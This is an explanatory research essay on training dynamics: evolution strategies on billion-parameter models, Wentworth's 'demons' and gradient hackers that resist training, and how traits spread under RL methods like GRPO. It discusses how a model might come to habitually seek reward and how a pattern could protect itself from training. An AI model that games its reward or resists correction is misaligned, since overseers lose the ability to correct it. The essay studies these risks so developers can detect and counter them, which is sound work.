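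In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies (ES) to train all the weights of language models with billions of parameters, which many researchers had thought impractical. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) used ES to train a model of about 7 billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles and an arithmetic game, with 30 copies per step. For much of the training, every copy scored worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving.

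This is possible because the update formula doesn't contain the parent's score. If the parent scores 6 and two copies score 5 and 3, the copies' Z values are +1 and −1, and the parent moves towards the first copy's noise and away from the second's. Comparing two copies that are both worse than the parent can therefore still give a good direction. With smaller noise, more copies beat the parent but progress was slower, because tiny changes in the weights made the score vary erratically and hid the useful differences.

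These runs seem to conflict with the idea that ES favours robust networks. Before training, noise of the size used barely changed the average score on the training problems. After 100 steps it clearly lowered the score, and after 500 steps the noisy copies in the Sudoku run scored several standard deviations below the parent. The parent had become more sensitive to noise in absolute terms, perhaps because a model that can't yet solve the puzzles scores too low for noise to reduce its score much. A fair test would compare the ES-trained model with an equally good model trained by gradients, as the humanoid experiment did.

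Dailey and colleagues estimate that, for every unit an ES update moves the model in a useful direction, it moves the model about 15,000 units in directions irrelevant to the task. They report that Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that the total distance travelled matches that of a random walk to within a few percent. With a step size of 0.0005 and 30 copies, each weight drifts by about 0.002 over 500 steps, twice the noise that makes a copy fail.

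The parent survives this drift because the averaged noise in one update is about an eleventh as large as the noise in a copy. Harm grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the noise in an update does less than a hundredth as much harm. Later updates can also correct drift that lowers the reward, but drift in directions that do not affect the reward can accumulate.

Gradient descent doesn't change parts of a model that have no effect on the training examples, except through weight decay, while ES gradually randomizes them, much as crossover replaces the contents of an intron. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models lose earlier abilities during ES training. This randomization could contribute to the loss, although forgetting has other possible causes.

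Conjecture expected gradient hackers to show up much more clearly if developers trained networks with weaker methods such as genetic algorithms. Under evolution strategies (ES), a harmful part would have to withstand both the random noise added to the weights and the average update, which still follows the gradient of the average reward across the perturbed networks. ES favours networks that tolerate random changes to all their weights, and padding does not provide that tolerance.

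### Demons in imperfect search

A pattern in a network might grow stronger because it obstructs training. *Demons in Imperfect Search*, a short story by John Wentworth, imagines a ball that rolls down a high-dimensional hill by gradient descent. A small bump separates it from a steep drop. As the ball rolls, the bump grows, its path narrows and high walls close in on both sides. Wentworth uses the word "demons" for patterns that exploit an imperfect search to perpetuate themselves.

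*Tessellating Hills* looks for demons in a simple model, gradient descent on a mathematical function, and finds that they can form. A function of just two variables is enough to show how a wall can grow:

L = −x − 2y cos x

The term −x slopes steadily downhill, so on its own it would keep x rising. The second term adds a row of hills and valleys along x, and y determines how high they are. Training starts at x = 0 and y = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. At first there are no hills, and x rises. But raising y also lowers the loss, because cos x is near 1 when x is near 0. After seven steps x peaks at 0.42, then falls back while y keeps growing. By the time y is 5, x has returned to 0.1 and the hill in front of it is about 17 units high.

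The wall grows because a higher wall comes with a deeper valley, and the search happens to be in that valley. The process does not select between rival patterns, and the function contains no prediction of where x would otherwise go. But the trap does hold one variable in a particular place, which dilution cannot do.

The trap depends on strong hills. With 0.5 instead of 2 in the formula, x rolls over every hill and y only moves up and down. *Tessellating Hills* has a similar limitation. Its function is designed so that patterns tend to strengthen themselves, so it shows that such patterns are possible but not that they are common in neural networks. Finite step size also limits the trap in the two-variable example. After about 50 steps, y passes 10 and the curvature passes 2/η, which is 20, so x starts overshooting from one side of the valley to the other instead of settling. The same instability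 drives networks out of steep regions, so it also works against narrow traps.

In real training, a demon would need some link between strengthening itself and lowering the loss, and that link would have to last while every other weight changed. Random batches and a changing learning rate would make this harder. A network that stops improving may also have simply reached a flat region or an ordinary valley, so identifying a demon would require evidence that training made the obstacle grow.

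### Why traits spread in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is closer to selection, because a model's outputs compete for probability. Besides their language-model runs, Soubki and colleagues checked Price's equation in a simulation small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They included a useless trait that could be either more common or less common among good answers. Training rewarded only the quality of the answers, but the trait spread when it tended to accompany good answers and declined when it tended to accompany bad ones. The researchers also point out that a trait cannot spread if no answer displays it, however strong the association would be.

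The amount of variation matters for behaviours that the reward does favour or oppose, too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concerns GRPO, a method that generates a group of answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the others in its group. It predicts how fast a behaviour spreads from two quantities, the share π of answers that show it and its reward advantage g:

dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

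L is the log odds, log(π/(1 − π)), and κη is a constant of the training method. The researchers fitted κη to a single run and compared predictions of this kind with 318 runs. Starting share and reward advantage together predicted the outcome more accurately than starting share alone.

The factor π(1 − π) slows change in very common behaviours, which resembles protection. It is 0.25 when half of the answers show a behaviour, but about 0.01 when 99% do. If the reward turns against a behaviour that is already in 99% of answers, its log-odds fall 25 times more slowly than they would at 50%, and its share falls over 600 times more slowly. In a group of eight answers, there is a 92% chance (0.99⁸) that all eight show the behaviour, which leaves no alternative to compare it with. A nearly universal trait is therefore hard for reinforcement learning to remove, although it has no shield and need not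 have spread for its own benefit. The cause is a lack of variation, which can also protect a part in an evolutionary search. Here it preserves particular content, whichever behaviour has become common. Developers can get around this by training directly on examples of the alternative.

Training can also favour a common behaviour that is no better than its alternatives. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines two ways of completing a task that differ only in ways that don't affect the reward. The one that starts out more common can become more common still. Suppose method A appears in 20% of attempts, method B appears in 10%, the rest fail, and a success earns 1. If each behaviour's logarithmic weight changes by its share times its reward advantage over the average, one update raises A to 25.4% and B to 11.9%. A gains more because the model tried it more often. *All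 Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), on training runs that collapse onto a single strategy, derives a related equation in which an answer's probability changes in proportion to its current value, with added noise.

These accounts explain why a trait spreads by its association with reward or its head start, and neither requires the trait to resist change. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make particular traits more common. The researchers express these pressures as measurable quantities in a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which they tested on several models and training methods. They aim to measure what made a misaligned trait spread instead of arguing about why it *should* spread, so that developers can change the part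 of the training responsible.

One trait of concern is *reward-seeking*, in which a model habitually reasons about how to get a high reward instead of just doing the task. *Physics of RL* compares it with ordinary task skills in a mathematical model. In a single environment, reward-seeking can dominate if it starts out more successful or if the trained model gets better at it faster. If practice is divided equally among 100 environments, a skill that works in only one of them gets 1% of the practice, but a strategy that transfers perfectly benefits from all of it. The mathematical model therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, although it takes more environments for reward-seeking to dominate when it starts out rarer.

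This prediction rests on assumptions that *Physics of RL* describes as strong and unrealistic. It assumes, for example, that improving at a task without reward-seeking does not help the model do the task with it, and that every attempt is either entirely reward-seeking or not at all. The proposed test is to train small language models with a known difference in skill and see whether reward-seeking spreads at the predicted rate. Reversing the reward afterwards would also test whether reward-seeking is protected. If it then declined more slowly than an equally common trait with the same reward disadvantage, its spread would have involved more than its association with reward.
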